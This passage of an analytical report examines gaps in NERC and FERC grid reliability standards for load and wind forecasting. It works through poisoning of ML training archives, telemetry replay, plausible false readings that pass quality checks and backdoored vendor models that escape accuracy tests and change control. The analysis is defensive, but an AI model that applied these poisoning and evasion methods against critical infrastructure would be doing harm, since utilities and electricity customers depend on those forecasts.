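The duty to respond applies to balancing authorities, transmission owners and operators, power plant owners and operators, and distribution providers. A weather company is none of these, so a balancing authority that wants the same terms from one has to put them in a contract.

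One requirement of TOP-003 also depends on a forecast. Specifications must provide for power plants to report fuel problems, minimum operating temperatures and other limits "during local forecasted cold weather." During the Texas freeze of 2021, similar reports from wind plants helped vendors correct their forecasts. If an attacker made the forecast too warm, some plant owners might not realize they had to notify the operator, and the forecast would then lack the information most likely to correct it.

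The next versions add little for forecasting. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) approved TOP-003-8 and IRO-010-6, which will apply from April 1, 2029. The added data cover plants that connect through power electronics, mainly solar, wind and batteries, and FERC wanted them for modeling how those plants behave during disturbances. NERC has drafted a ninth version of TOP-003 as part of a project on operational studies, and its first ballot closed in August 2026, according to Coyne.

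### Checking real-time data after they arrive

Two more standards cover the quality of data an operator has already received. TOP-010 applies to transmission operators and balancing authorities, and IRO-018 to reliability coordinators. Both require a procedure for judging whether real-time data are good enough to use. The procedure must also show quality problems to the operators on duty and include steps for resolving them with whoever supplied the data.

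Simple checks can find many ordinary faults. If a 200 MW wind farm reports 250 MW, the reading is impossible. If its output stays at exactly 137.2 MW for an hour while the wind changes, the sensor or the connection has probably failed. But if the farm is producing 120 MW and reports 150 MW, the reading looks normal, so an attacker who understands the checks can send false readings that pass them.

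An auditor would look for the procedure and for evidence that staff follow it, such as records of bad readings they raised with the supplier. The operator decides how strict the tests are. Because both standards concern real-time data, they do not clearly require an operator to check a weather company's temperature forecast for tomorrow, even though the predicted temperature may affect the day-ahead load forecast more than any single meter reading.

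### A new standard that relies on forecasts

From April 1, 2027, balancing authorities will have to check regularly whether they will have enough energy for the days or weeks ahead. NERC's *BAL-007-1* contains the main requirements, but a slightly revised version, BAL-007-1.1, will take effect. The final ballot draft of *BAL-007-1* (2024) defines each assessment as covering five days to six weeks. The assessment period must start no later than two days after the operating day.

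The assessment must account for "forecasted or assumed Demand profiles," the fuel available to power plants, exchanges with neighboring areas and known limits on transmission. The balancing authority must carry out a plan it prepared in advance if the assessment shows an emergency in which the operator would have to call on customers to cut their use, or might have to disconnect them.

BAL-007 makes the demand forecast more important but adds no requirement to secure it. If an attacker lowers the forecast enough, the assessment will not show the emergency, and nothing will trigger the plan.

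The standard offers some protection by accident, because balancing authorities must test stress scenarios. One scenario must assume demand higher than the forecast, but the balancing authority decides how much higher. Suppose it adds 5% to a forecast peak of 20,000 MW and checks whether it could supply 21,000 MW. If an attacker has lowered the forecast from a correct value of 21,200 MW, even the stress scenario is 200 MW too low, though a 10% margin would have covered the difference.

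An auditor would ask to see the written process, the scenarios and evidence that the balancing authority ran its assessments on schedule. The auditor could find that the balancing authority had left out demand, but NERC's text gives the auditor no reason to check who could have changed the demand figures before the assessment began.

TOP-003-7 helps these forecasts more because its specifications must now include the data for energy assessments. It took effect six months ahead of BAL-007-1.1, which is not yet in effect, so balancing authorities can arrange to receive the data by an agreed secure method before they have to use it.

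### Links between power plants and control centers

Much of the data used in wind and solar forecasts comes from the plants themselves, but CIP-012 does not cover the link from a plant or substation to a control center. In its January 2026 roadmap for the CIP standards, NERC called this gap one of the most persistent risks to the grid.

Utilities often send plant data over lines leased from telecommunications companies. Several of the protocols they use are old and often have no built-in encryption or way to detect altered messages. Many also have no way to detect copies of old messages. An intruder could record a wind farm's readings on a windy afternoon and replay them on a calm one, causing the operator and its short-term forecast to overestimate the available wind power.

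The Salt Typhoon hacking campaign, which broke into major telecommunications networks around the world, recently gave NERC reason to worry about leased circuits. NERC found that many utilities assume these circuits are private, and it is unclear how many encrypt the data on them. It advised companies to treat all outside circuits as untrusted.

Encryption would usually be practical because a control center collects most plant readings at intervals and can tolerate a short delay. The main exceptions are signals that protect equipment within a fraction of a second, and forecasts do not need these signals.

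NERC recommended that its Reliability and Security Technical Committee assign a study of the problem in the near term. The study would lead to a standard authorization request, the formal first step toward a new or revised standard. As of August 27, 2026, Coyne's list of drafts open for comment or ballot included no revision of CIP-012, so the proposal had not visibly moved beyond the study stage. If the proposal took as long as CIP-003-11, FERC would approve a new rule around June 2029, and companies would then have time to comply.

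### Tracing five inputs through the rules

Load data from another control center have the best protection. A utility measures its load, collects the readings at its own control center and sends the total to the balancing authority. CIP-012 protects the total during that transfer, TOP-003 lets the balancing authority set accuracy criteria, and TOP-010 requires it to check the data it receives. The data are most vulnerable before the transfer. If someone falsifies the readings at the meters or on the way to the utility's control center, the total is already false when CIP-012 begins to protect it.

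CIP-012 may cover only part of the path that telemetry takes from a wind farm to the balancing authority. If a company runs ten large wind farms from one control center, the standard covers the link from that center to the balancing authority, at least for real-time data, but not the links from the farms to the center. It normally does not apply if an owner has a single farm and sends its data directly from the site. It also exempts a control center that sends only data about the plant or substation where it is located.

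Coverage under CIP-012 also depends on the type of reading. A wind farm's current output is real-time data, but its wind speed may be useful only for forecasting, so coverage of wind speed depends on whether the balancing authority lists it for real-time monitoring. TOP-003 can cover both readings over the whole route, but only if the farm's owner or operator is a registered entity.

These standards give a commercial weather feed almost no protection before it reaches the operator. The weather company has no control center as NERC defines the term, and it does not have to answer a data specification. If an intruder falsifies a temperature on the company's computers, the file may still arrive with a valid check value. The operator can ask for better security in its contract, but the data standards do not clearly require the operator to do so.

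Archived training data get only the protection of the system that stores them. If that system is on a corporate network, the CIP standards usually do not cover it. TOP-003 provides for corrections to data but does not require the operator to correct its archived copy. A false reading could therefore be corrected for dispatch and still be in the training data a year later.

The finished forecast is best protected when a covered system produces it and dispatch software in the same control center uses it. Protection varies when the forecast is sent elsewhere. A five-minute forecast sent between control centers may count as real-time data, but a day-ahead forecast does not. A transmission operator or reliability coordinator that needs the day-ahead forecast can still require the balancing authority to provide it, and the two can agree on a secure way to send it. The data standards don't protect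 an outside vendor's forecast until the operator receives it.

| Input | What the rules protect | Requirement | What they leave unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load data from another control center | Integrity and availability in transit, plus checks on quality | CIP-012 R1, TOP-003 R2 and R5, TOP-010 | Believable false readings from before the data reached the first control center |
| Wind farm telemetry | Real-time data between control centers, and transfers from registered companies under agreed terms | CIP-012 R1, TOP-003 R2 and R5, TOP-010 for real-time data | The link from the farm under CIP-012, and farms whose owners and operators are not registered |
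| Commercial weather feed | Nothing before it reaches the operator | None that binds the weather company | Both integrity and truth, except through a contract |
| Archived training data | The system that stores them, if the CIP standards cover it | CIP-003 to CIP-011, depending on the system's rating | Archives on corporate or vendor computers, and false data already in any archive |
| Finished forecast | A five-minute forecast between control centers if it counts as real-time data, and a day-ahead forecast that a registered operator demands | CIP-012 R1 for the first, TOP-003 or IRO-010 for the second | Day-ahead forecasts under CIP-012, and vendors' forecasts before they arrive |

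## What must a utility check when it buys a forecasting tool?

A US utility that buys forecasting software for a high- or medium-impact system must assess the security risks of the product and its vendor under a written plan. Before installing most software, it must check that the files came from the vendor and that nobody altered them, if the vendor provides a way to do so. No reliability standard requires the utility to find out what data the model was trained on, or whether the vendor will retrain it after the sale.

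CIP-013, NERC's standard on supply chain risk, requires the written plan. In Order No. 912, FERC (2025) directed NERC to strengthen the supply chain standards, noting that attackers have used suppliers to insert malicious software, tamper with hardware and gain remote access to customers' systems.

### What CIP-013 requires

The version now in force, CIP-013-2, has three requirements. R1 requires the plan itself. When the utility plans a purchase, it must identify and assess the risks of installing the vendor's equipment or software, and of switching from one vendor to another. The plan must also include a process for addressing six topics during procurement:

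- notice from the vendor of security incidents involving its product or service
- coordination of the response to those incidents
- notice when one of the vendor's staff should no longer have access
- disclosure of known vulnerabilities in the product
- verification that software and patches are genuine and unaltered
- control of the vendor's remote access

R2 requires the utility to carry out the plan. Under R3, it must review the plan at least every 15 months, and the senior manager in charge of CIP compliance must approve it.

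A utility can largely choose how it checks a forecasting vendor. ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Supply Chain Cyber Security Requirement in Depth Part 3* (2019) describes the original version of the supply chain requirement as plan-based, objective-based and risk-based. One utility may send the vendor a long questionnaire while another relies on an outside certificate, and both may comply. Either way, the utility needs the vendor's help. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power expects its process to require vendor cooperation, according to its *Supply Chain Cyber Security Risk Management Plan* (2024).

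The six topics suit ordinary software better than machine-learning models. For example, a vendor that finds false readings in its archive of past load, but no sign of an intruder, might not consider this a security incident or a software vulnerability. A utility that had asked for notice of both might then never hear about the false readings.

### Which purchases the standard covers

CIP-013 can apply to balancing authorities, reliability coordinators, distribution providers, and the owners and operators of power plants and transmission, according to *Cyber Security*, a Texas Reliability Entity presentation (Rosemond, 2025). But it covers only their high- and medium-impact BES Cyber Systems and the systems that control electronic and physical access to them. A balancing authority with 1,200 MW of generation normally has low-impact systems, so it doesn't need a CIP-013 plan to buy a forecasting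 server. *Supply Chain Compromise*, a web page from MRO, another Regional Entity, says the supply chain rules for low-impact systems focus on vendors' remote access.

The standard also leaves out Protected Cyber Assets, such as a day-ahead forecasting server that other rules cover only because it is inside a security perimeter. The utility must patch the server and control access to it, but does not have to assess its vendor before the purchase.

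The planning process applied only to procurements on or after October 1, 2020, according to NERC's *Supply Chain Small Group Advisory*. From the same date, the software source and integrity checks in CIP-010 also applied to existing systems.

| Purchase | Does CIP-013-2 apply? |
|---|---|
| Five-minute forecasting software for a high-impact control-center server | Yes |
| Day-ahead server inside the security perimeter, if it is only a Protected Cyber Asset | No |
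| Forecasting server at a control center whose systems all rate low | No |
| Day-ahead software on the corporate network | Normally no |
| Subscription to a weather feed | Probably not, because the planning duty concerns buying protected systems |

### What the utility does not have to obtain

CIP-013 requires a utility to have a process for asking vendors for security commitments, but it does not oblige vendors to agree. Requirement R2 does not cover the actual terms of the contract or the vendor's performance under it, and it does not require the utility to renegotiate existing contracts.

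If a forecasting vendor refuses a utility's request to report vulnerabilities within two days, the utility can still comply with CIP-013 if it follows its plan, for example by recording the refusal and restricting the software's network connections. If the vendor agrees but later breaks its promise, the utility has not violated CIP-013. It must still meet its other duties, though, and could violate CIP-007 if the vendor's silence left a covered server without an available security patch.

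This makes sense for a standard that binds only the buyer, since NERC cannot fine a utility for another company's refusal to negotiate. But it also means that a utility can pass a CIP-013 audit with very few promises from its forecasting vendor.

### What Order No. 912 changes

CIP-013-2 covers planning, buying and deploying a system, according to NERC's *CIP-013-2 Implementation Guidance* (2020). It does not require a new assessment if the product sits in a warehouse for four years or the vendor changes owners. During audits, FERC staff found several gaps in companies' supply chain plans.

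In Order No. 912, issued in September 2025, FERC directed NERC to close these gaps. New or revised standards must limit how long a utility can wait between its first risk assessment and installation before it must update the assessment. They must also require utilities to reassess vendors, products and services periodically, and to document, track and respond to the risks they identify. Finally, the supply chain standards must cover Protected Cyber Assets, a requirement nobody opposed.

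The time limit was more controversial. Most commenters wanted utilities to set their own criteria, or to reassess after events such as a merger or a newly discovered flaw. Trade associations worried that a strict deadline could delay the use of spare equipment after a failure. FERC agreed that utilities would probably find more risks by using their own criteria than by following a fixed deadline, but it kept a maximum time limit as a backstop and let NERC decide its length.

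Trade associations also asked what a utility should do if it found a problem partway through a contract, since changing vendors is often not feasible. FERC answered that the utility would follow its own plan and, at minimum, document and track the risk. A utility that learned its forecasting vendor had become less secure could therefore record the problem and keep using the product.

### Why FERC dropped the duty to check vendors' answers

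FERC originally proposed to go further in 2024, by making utilities take steps to validate the completeness and accuracy of what vendors tell them. If a forecasting vendor stated that only six employees can edit its training data, for instance, the utility would have had to confirm this, for example by reviewing an outside auditor's report.

NERC and the Bonneville Power Administration supported the proposal. The ISO/RTO Council, which represents regional grid operators, did not oppose it but warned that validation was difficult and could be too expensive. Public power utilities and trade associations opposed it. FERC and NERC staff then held a workshop in March 2025, where participants generally agreed that there should not be a mandatory rule.

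Opponents argued that an auditor would struggle to decide how much validation was enough, and that the work would burden utilities. They said utilities often lack the leverage to make vendors cooperate. Outside audits and certificates could help, but participants questioned their cost and whether the market for them was ready.

Participants did not dispute that relying only on vendors' answers is risky, and FERC agreed. But it found the practical objections persuasive, so it dropped the requirement that utilities validate vendors' information and encouraged them to do so voluntarily. It also asked NERC to consider the workshop testimony when drafting the new standards.

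The decision affects machine-learning products more than most software. A utility can test a forecasting model's accuracy, but a backdoored model would probably pass. The utility would have to rely on what the vendor says about how it trained the model and who had access to it, and no rule requires the utility to check those claims.

### Where the new standard stands

NERC is carrying out the order through Project 2025-06, which is drafting CIP-013-4 and a companion revision of the change control standard, CIP-010-6. These would replace CIP-013-3 and CIP-010-5, which FERC has approved but most companies do not have to follow until July 2028.

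*2025-06 Project Update* (Johnson, 2026) presents an April 2026 draft under which a utility would repeat its risk assessment before deployment if the last one was more than 24 months old for a high-impact system, or 36 months for a medium-impact one. This requirement would also cover spare equipment and emergency repairs. After deployment, the utility would reassess periodically and document, track and respond to the risks it found.

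The draft lets the utility set the interval for those later reassessments because FERC did not order a specific one, according to NERC's *Project 2025-06 FAQ Document* (2026). The draft would cover products bought before CIP-013 existed, including those their vendors no longer support, so it would apply to a forecasting program installed in a covered system in 2018.

NERC also explains that utilities assess each product, not each device, so a utility that buys ten relays with the same hardware and firmware can assess them once. It is unclear how this applies to a forecasting product whose model changes every week under the same version number. The utility might treat its original assessment as still valid, although the model it assessed is no longer running. It could avoid this by listing major retraining in its plan as a reason to reassess.

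NERC planned a comment and ballot period for the first draft of CIP-013-4 from May 26 to July 9, 2026. *NERC CIP-013-4 and the Next Wave of Supply Chain Risk*, a vendor briefing from Fortress Information Security, described the draft as open for comment and an initial ballot. The drafting team then scheduled eight meetings in August, according to the August 27 agenda of the Texas Reliability Entity (Texas RE, 2026). The agenda listed ballot results for several other projects but not for this one.

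Order No. 912 contains two deadlines, 18 months from the date of issue in one passage and 18 months from the effective date in another. NERC is working to the later deadline and plans to finish by May 21, 2027. Its draft plan would give companies at least 18 months after approval to comply. If FERC took 15 months to review the standard, as it did with CIP-003-11, the new duties would start around April 2030.

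A separate federal measure could affect purchases sooner. On August 26, 2026, the President declared a national emergency over foreign-produced equipment for the bulk-power system. The order covers software and vendors' remote access, according to Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026* (2026). It does not exempt equipment already in use, and DOE took comments until October 9 on how to treat that equipment and how to define "foreign-produced" (Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026)). The rules DOE writes will probably determine whether a forecasting model trained abroad counts as foreign-produced.

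### When the model changes but the baseline does not

CIP-010-4, the change control standard now in force, requires a utility to keep a configuration baseline for each covered high- or medium-impact system. The baseline includes the system's commercial, open-source and custom software. The utility must authorize any change from the baseline and, for high-impact systems, check for unauthorized changes at least once every 35 days.

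Before changing an operating system or commercial software, or applying a patch, the utility must verify the identity of the software's source and the integrity of the files, if the source provides a way to do so. A common method is a digital signature, which shows that the file came from the vendor and that nobody has changed it since. This requirement does not cover custom software, so a forecasting program written for one utility could be exempt.

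Suppose a balancing authority runs version 4.2 of a vendor's day-ahead forecasting program inside its energy management system. On Monday, given a forecast high of 95°F, the model predicts a peak net load of 21,200 MW. On Tuesday the program retrains on the latest data, in which an intruder has lowered the archived loads for recent hot evenings by about 6%. Given the same inputs, the new model predicts only 20,000 MW.

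| Item | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Forecasting program | Version 4.2 | Version 4.2 |
| Open network ports | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Security patches | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Forecast from identical inputs | 21,200 MW | 20,000 MW |

If the utility records only the program's version, retraining does not count as a change to the baseline, so nobody has to authorize it and the 35-day check does not detect it. The vendor's digital signature on the program also remains valid if an attacker changes the training data, because the program itself is unchanged.

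Existing change control arguably already covers changes to a forecasting model. The baseline must include custom software, and a utility could treat each trained model as custom software with its own version number. NERC's definition of a Cyber Asset also includes the data in the device. Ampyx Cyber notes that utilities already have mature processes for managing change, and suggests that they ask under CIP-010 which changes to models and data sources can alter behavior.

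A utility can adopt this reading, but an auditor would struggle to impose it because the baseline items in CIP-010-4 do not include data or trained models. If every change in data counted, a utility would have to authorize changes to its load archive throughout the day. Frequent retraining causes a similar problem. ERCOT retrains its large-load model daily, so approving each new model would require 365 decisions a year. A utility could instead approve the retraining process once, set limits on how far a new model may differ from the old one, and review only the models that exceed them.

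Even under the broader reading, when the baseline of a high-impact system changes, CIP-010 requires the utility to test whether the change weakens security controls such as passwords and firewall rules, but not to test the forecast. In the example, the utility could authorize Tuesday's model, confirm that all its security controls still work, and start using a forecast that is 1,200 MW too low.

### What a buyer could ask for

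A contract can fill some of these gaps. The table lists six terms that would help a buyer investigate or reverse a bad model. No reliability standard requires any of them, although some overlap with existing duties.

| Contract term | How it would help | Closest existing duty |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the training data | Shows who could have altered the data | CIP-013 requires a general risk assessment of the product |
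| Model version history | Shows which model produced a given forecast | CIP-010 requires a record of software, but does not mention trained models |
| Notice before retraining | Gives the buyer time to compare the old and new models | CIP-013 plans must address notice of incidents and vulnerabilities, but not routine changes |
| Test results | Show how the new model performs, including on extreme days | CIP-010 requires tests of security controls on high-impact systems when the baseline changes |
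| Audit rights | Let the buyer or an outside expert check the vendor's answers | None, since FERC dropped its validation proposal |
| A way back to the previous model | Lets the operator replace a bad model quickly | CIP-009 requires backups for recovering a covered system, but not a copy of each earlier model |

Whenever a model version changes, Ampyx Cyber recommends that utilities record the provider, the model's identifier and date, the release notes, the validation results and the decision on whether to return to the earlier version. It also recommends recording what notice the vendor's contract promises and how to turn off features that the vendor adds.

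The buyer should make these terms specific, because a promise of "model history" may mean a list of product releases, which would show only version 4.2 in the example. The buyer needs a separate identifier for each trained model and a record of the data used to train it. An investigator could then match Tuesday's forecast to the new model and find the altered records.

Advance notice of retraining works well for a model that changes four times a year, but not for one that retrains continuously. With continuous retraining, the buyer could ask the vendor to run each new model beside the old one on the same inputs and send an alert if their forecasts differ by more than, say, 2%. Tuesday's model would have triggered that alert, but a backdoored model might not trigger it.

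Performance payments like ERCOT's give vendors a reason to fix models that are regularly wrong, but a backdoored model could still earn full payment for years. A buyer also cannot tell from accuracy targets whether an intruder or unusual weather caused a particular forecast error.

### Small utilities have less power to negotiate

A large grid operator can ask for special terms, such as ERCOT's payment formula for wind forecasts, because its business is valuable to a forecasting company. A city-owned utility with one small contract may have to accept the vendor's standard terms or go without the product.

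When public power utilities opposed the validation rule before FERC, they proposed that NERC or the government approve a common set of security protocols for suppliers. Other commenters asked for a central library of information about vendors, so that hundreds of utilities would not have to send similar questionnaires. FERC saw potential value in a shared source but did not order NERC to create one.

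Amazon Web Services, itself a supplier, urged FERC to let utilities rely on existing outside certifications. This would be cheaper for a small buyer than a private audit. But a general security certificate may cover a company's employee logins and data centers and not how the company trains its models, so the buyer would still have to check what the certificate covers.

Standard contract language could help small utilities more directly, because a vendor might accept terms that many customers request together. In June, the North American Energy Standards Board (NAESB, 2026) was considering business practices to support Order No. 912. A model clause on retraining would fit among those practices, though nothing suggests the board plans to write one.

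### Many operators may depend on one supplier

CIP-013 requires each utility to assess its own purchases, but it does not require anyone to count how many neighboring utilities use the same forecasting product or weather feed. There seems to be no public count either, so the size of the risk from this shared dependence is unknown.

Shared forecast errors are more dangerous than separate ones because an operator that is short of power often turns to its neighbors first. Suppose five neighboring balancing authorities each expect a net load of 4,000 MW and hold 200 MW of reserves. If one operator's net load is 6% above its forecast, it needs another 240 MW, 40 MW more than its reserves. Its four neighbors hold 800 MW between them and can probably help if the transmission lines have room.

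If all five operators bought the same compromised product, each would be 40 MW short at the same time. None would have reserves to sell, and the region would be 200 MW short. This could happen even if each operator had followed its own supply chain plan perfectly.

As with weather vendors, buying from different forecasting companies helps only if they use different data. MISO's ability to switch between wind forecasts, for instance, would not help if both vendors had used the same false weather data. NERC advises utilities to use their supply chain plans to identify the risks of third-party software in purchased equipment. A buyer could extend this approach to data by asking each forecasting vendor to name its weather suppliers and report any changes.

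A widely used vendor also has advantages. It can spread the cost of a good security team over many customers, and an error that appears at five utilities at once may be easier to recognize than an error at one. But customers have to compare their errors to notice the pattern, and CIP-013 does not require that.

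## What changes when the vendor runs the forecast in the cloud?

When a vendor runs a forecasting model in the cloud, the utility keeps any duties it has under the CIP standards but loses direct access to much of the evidence an auditor would want. A utility can receive a day-ahead forecast from a hosted service without violating any CIP standard, and since 2024 it has had a clear way to store sensitive system information in the cloud. But if a hosted model counts as part of a high- or medium-impact system, the utility probably can't show that it complies.

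### Why the standards fit hosted services badly

The CIP standards date from when utilities kept their computers on their own premises. According to FERC staff's 2025 audit report, the versions now in force do not mention cloud services. The standards don't prohibit cloud services either, so the difficulty is in proving compliance.

The standards are designed to protect devices, which makes them hard to apply to the services a cloud provider sells. Folkerth (2026), in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Update*, points out that some cloud products are "serverless." The provider runs the customer's code wherever it has room, so the customer has no particular machine to list. The standards also rely heavily on a network boundary, whereas cloud security depends more on checking the identity of each user and program.

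FERC staff describe several kinds of evidence that a utility can collect on its own premises but not easily from a provider.

| Requirement | What the utility must do | Difficulty in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-004-7 R3 | Check the identity and background of people with access | The provider's staff do not work for the utility, which may be unable to confirm the checks |
| CIP-010-4 R1 | Keep a baseline of software, ports and patches | Providers often hide these details from customers |
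| CIP-010-4 R1.6 | Verify the source and integrity of new software | The provider controls the software |
| CIP-010-4 R3.1 | Assess vulnerabilities at least every 15 months | The provider is unlikely to allow active testing. The requirement also accepts a paper review, but that needs the provider's information |

CIP-006 requires a controlled physical boundary around high-impact systems and many medium-impact ones, but the cloud provider decides who enters its data center.

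An auditor has to request evidence from the utility rather than the cloud provider. NERC's rules require owners, operators and users of the grid to hand over documents for an audit, and a cloud provider is normally none of these. The utility can produce only what its contract entitles it to. A software vendor may run its product on another company's cloud, as Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026) notes. The utility may then have no contract with the company that holds the evidence.

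### A service that only sends a forecast

Suppose a vendor predicts tomorrow's net load from weather data and public records, and the utility downloads the result every hour. The vendor receives nothing sensitive and cannot log in to the utility's systems.

If the forecast goes to an ordinary corporate computer, CIP requirements normally don't apply. If it goes to a high-impact system, CIP-005 requires the utility to explicitly permit that connection, record the reason and block everything it has not permitted. The utility must also patch the receiving computer under CIP-007 and maintain its baseline configuration under CIP-010. It can do all of this today because it owns the equipment.

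None of these duties covers the model, so the utility can comply fully while using a forecast that an intruder at the vendor has falsified.

### A service that also receives sensitive data

Some hosted services need utility data that may include BES Cyber System Information (BCSI), the sensitive details about protected systems that CIP-004 restricts. *BCSI in the Cloud* (Faulhefer, 2026) gives network diagrams, firewall rules and access lists as examples. The definition of BCSI excludes isolated details that pose no threat by themselves, such as a device name.

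Most of the data a forecasting model uses is therefore not BCSI. A load reading of 5,000 MW does not help anyone log in to a control center. The vendor is more likely to receive BCSI while setting up the service, for example in a diagram showing how to connect to the utility's data archive.

The archive is harder to classify. Years of load data could help an attacker train a substitute model and use it to design false inputs, which is arguably a security threat. But the data would not give an attacker access to a protected system, so a utility could reasonably treat them as ordinary business records.

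Before 2024, the access rules for BCSI focused on where a company stored it. A utility could not easily show that it controlled a storage location inside a provider's data center. Two revised standards changed this on January 1, 2024. CIP-004-7 bases access on who can "obtain and use" the information, and CIP-011-3 clarifies that a company can protect it with encryption. If a utility encrypts a network diagram and keeps the key, the provider can store the file but cannot read it.

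Under R6 of CIP-004-7, the utility must authorize each person's access to BCSI based on need, verify it at least every 15 months and remove it when the need ends. FERC staff found that companies generally had suitable policies and controls for BCSI in the cloud. Auditors will keep checking, since NERC's 2027 audit priorities still include R6 and pair BCSI with cloud security, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan*.

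Encryption helps less when a vendor runs forecasts than when it only stores files, because a forecasting service normally has to decrypt its inputs to calculate anything. Faulhefer warns that a provider able to decrypt the data probably has access to it in practice. The utility would then need to identify and approve each vendor employee who can read the BCSI. Removing server addresses and similar details before sending the data would usually be simpler.

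These rules apply only to information about high- and medium-impact systems. They protect its confidentiality but not the accuracy of forecasts, so a vendor could keep every network diagram secret and still train its model on corrupted load data.

### A service that drives dispatch

If a hosted model sends its five-minute forecast straight to the dispatch software without human review, a false forecast could cause harm within the 15-minute limit, just as one from a model in the control center could. But it is debatable whether the vendor's computers then become part of the utility's BES Cyber System.

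On a narrow reading, the vendor is an outside source of data, like a weather company, and the standards cover only the utility's receiving system. The consultant Tom Alrich supports a narrow approach in *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?*, arguing that hosted software has a real-time effect on the grid only if it connects directly to a sensor or to equipment that acts on the grid. Other hosted software would at most fall under the BCSI rules.

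But NERC's definition requires only that misuse would cause harm within its time limit, not that there be a direct connection. The broader reading is especially strong if a utility moves its own five-minute model from the control center to a vendor's cloud, because that looks more like outsourcing part of a covered system than buying data. FERC has said since 2008 that outsourced work must be consistent with the standards.

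Under the broader reading, the utility would need evidence for more than 100 requirements and parts of requirements. Energy Central's *What cloud risks does CIP need to address* concludes that cloud providers will not be able to supply this evidence.

| What the hosted service does | CIP requirements that apply | What the utility cannot show today |
|---|---|---|
| Only sends a forecast | CIP-005, CIP-007 and CIP-010 for a high- or medium-impact receiving system, and normally none on a corporate network | Nothing, because the duties concern its own equipment |
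| Also receives BCSI | The same, plus CIP-004-7 R6 and CIP-011-3 | Nothing in principle, if it controls who at the vendor can read the BCSI |
| Drives dispatch automatically | The same for the receiving system and any BCSI. On the broader reading, nearly all the CIP standards for the vendor's computers as well | On the broader reading, background checks (CIP-004-7 R3), the physical boundary (CIP-006-6), and baselines and vulnerability assessments (CIP-010-4 R1 and R3) |

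A utility can avoid the problem by running the five-minute model itself. It could also pass the vendor's forecast through its own checking tool, as MISO does for wind. This would strengthen the argument that the vendor only supplies data.

### What FERC's auditors found in 2025

FERC staff found two companies that had moved security functions to the cloud and could not demonstrate compliance with CIP-004-7 and CIP-010-4. One used a hosted product to run its building access system. The other used a cloud provider for multi-factor authentication, including for remote connections to devices inside its security perimeter. Neither had a documented agreement on roles, responsibilities and security controls. These services did not make forecasts, but a hosted forecasting model covered by the standards would need the same kinds of evidence.

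Some vendors advertised their cloud services as CIP compliant. Their products could restrict entry to a secure area, as CIP-006 requires, but could not meet other standards that applied to the same system. A utility that hears this claim from a forecasting vendor should ask which requirements the claim covers.

Companies with only low-impact systems can use cloud services because far fewer requirements apply to them. But a company that adds power plants may move up to medium impact and no longer be able to show compliance. Folkerth reports that some smaller companies already run power plant control centers in the cloud and are growing past the 1,500 MW threshold.

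The auditors also told companies to keep written evidence of their contractors' work. At one company, a contractor scanned for vulnerabilities, reviewed the results and decided which to fix first, without the company's involvement. FERC staff said the company and contractor should have met regularly to set priorities. A utility would be in a similar position if its forecasting vendor tested each new model and reported only that it had passed.

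FERC staff advise companies to keep verifying that no component of their high- and medium-impact systems is in the cloud. When companies use third parties, FERC staff suggest written agreements, automatic alerts about the third party's actions, and keeping the third party's employees, infrastructure and data within the continental United States.

### The proposed 100-series

NERC is trying to solve the evidence problem through Project 2023-09. The project began with a July 2023 request from ISO New England, the developer EDF Renewables and a committee of the ISO/RTO Council, according to NERC's *Standard Authorization Request (SAR)* (2024).

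The drafting team spent the first eight months of 2025 trying to fit cloud services into the existing standards and cover the remaining issues in one new standard. Folkerth, a team member speaking only for himself, says this required too many changes and would have made the new standard huge. The team decided instead to write a parallel set, the "100-series." CIP-102, for example, would be the cloud counterpart of CIP-002.

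A utility would have to use the 100-series for any covered system with a cloud component. For other covered systems, it could choose either the 100-series or the existing standards, but the two sets would never apply to the same system at once. HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), a training company's guide, describes a utility that keeps its energy management system under the existing standards and puts a cloud-hosted data archive under the new ones.

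The new standards would state what a utility has to achieve and let it choose the method. For example, one might require the utility to authorize, control and monitor access without specifying the technology. The utility would describe its approach and the cloud provider's tasks in a system security plan, which a senior manager or delegate would approve at least every 15 months. At an audit, the utility would show that it had carried out the plan. Under the project's scope, the team must also consider third-party certifications, so a provider's certificate might replace some evidence the utility cannot collect.

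This approach could suit forecasting models that retrain often. *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, mentions protecting configurations that affect system security as a possible objective. A utility might find that objective easier to apply to a trained model than CIP-010's fixed list of baseline items.

NERC received 45 sets of comments, representing about 85 companies, on a white paper about the idea. Folkerth describes overwhelming support for a parallel series of standards. But many commenters did not want to maintain two sets indefinitely and asked for a plan to retire the old one. Others asked for field trials and guidance on writing the security plans.

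The series is far from taking effect. NERC posted drafts of four of about 12 standards for informal comment from July 8 to August 21, 2026. The team had planned a first ballot for September, but Alrich reports that it now expects balloting to start in early 2027 at the soonest. Morgan Lewis gives the end of 2027 as the target for completing the project. If NERC met that target and FERC took 15 months to review the standards, as it did with CIP-003-11, approval would come around March 2029.

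Companies would then need time to comply, though NERC could let them start early, as it did with the virtualization standards. Alrich doubts companies will implement the 100-series before 2030.

### Is the work too slow, and would auditors be able to use it?

Energy Central's *Is the cloud safe for the Bulk Electric System?* argues that seven small changes to the existing standards would probably be enough, and that a comprehensive rewrite will take years. The team's failed attempt to revise those standards is evidence against small changes being enough, although the team may have tried to change more than was necessary.

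The ballot record gives more reason to expect delay. In 2026 through August, 82% of initial ballots on NERC projects failed, as did 59% of third ballots, according to NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026). NERC expects Project 2023-09 to take about 7,080 hours of experts' time, roughly a third of the total for the nine projects it hopes to finish before adopting a new drafting process in late 2027. In April 2026, however, Alrich worried that hurried drafting would produce standards that did little good.

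Flexible standards may also be hard to audit. Morgan Lewis expects companies to be less certain what the requirements mean and to need more documentation to justify their choices. The cloud provider would still hold some of the evidence, so the utility's contract would have to require the provider to keep and share it.

Alrich objects that the drafts would apply to "cyber services or systems" without defining either a service or a system. One auditor might count a hosted program as a single service, while another might count each of the hundreds of software components inside it. In 2013, NERC similarly left "programmable" undefined in its definition of a protected device. Companies and auditors eventually reached an unwritten understanding, but an auditor could change his or her mind.

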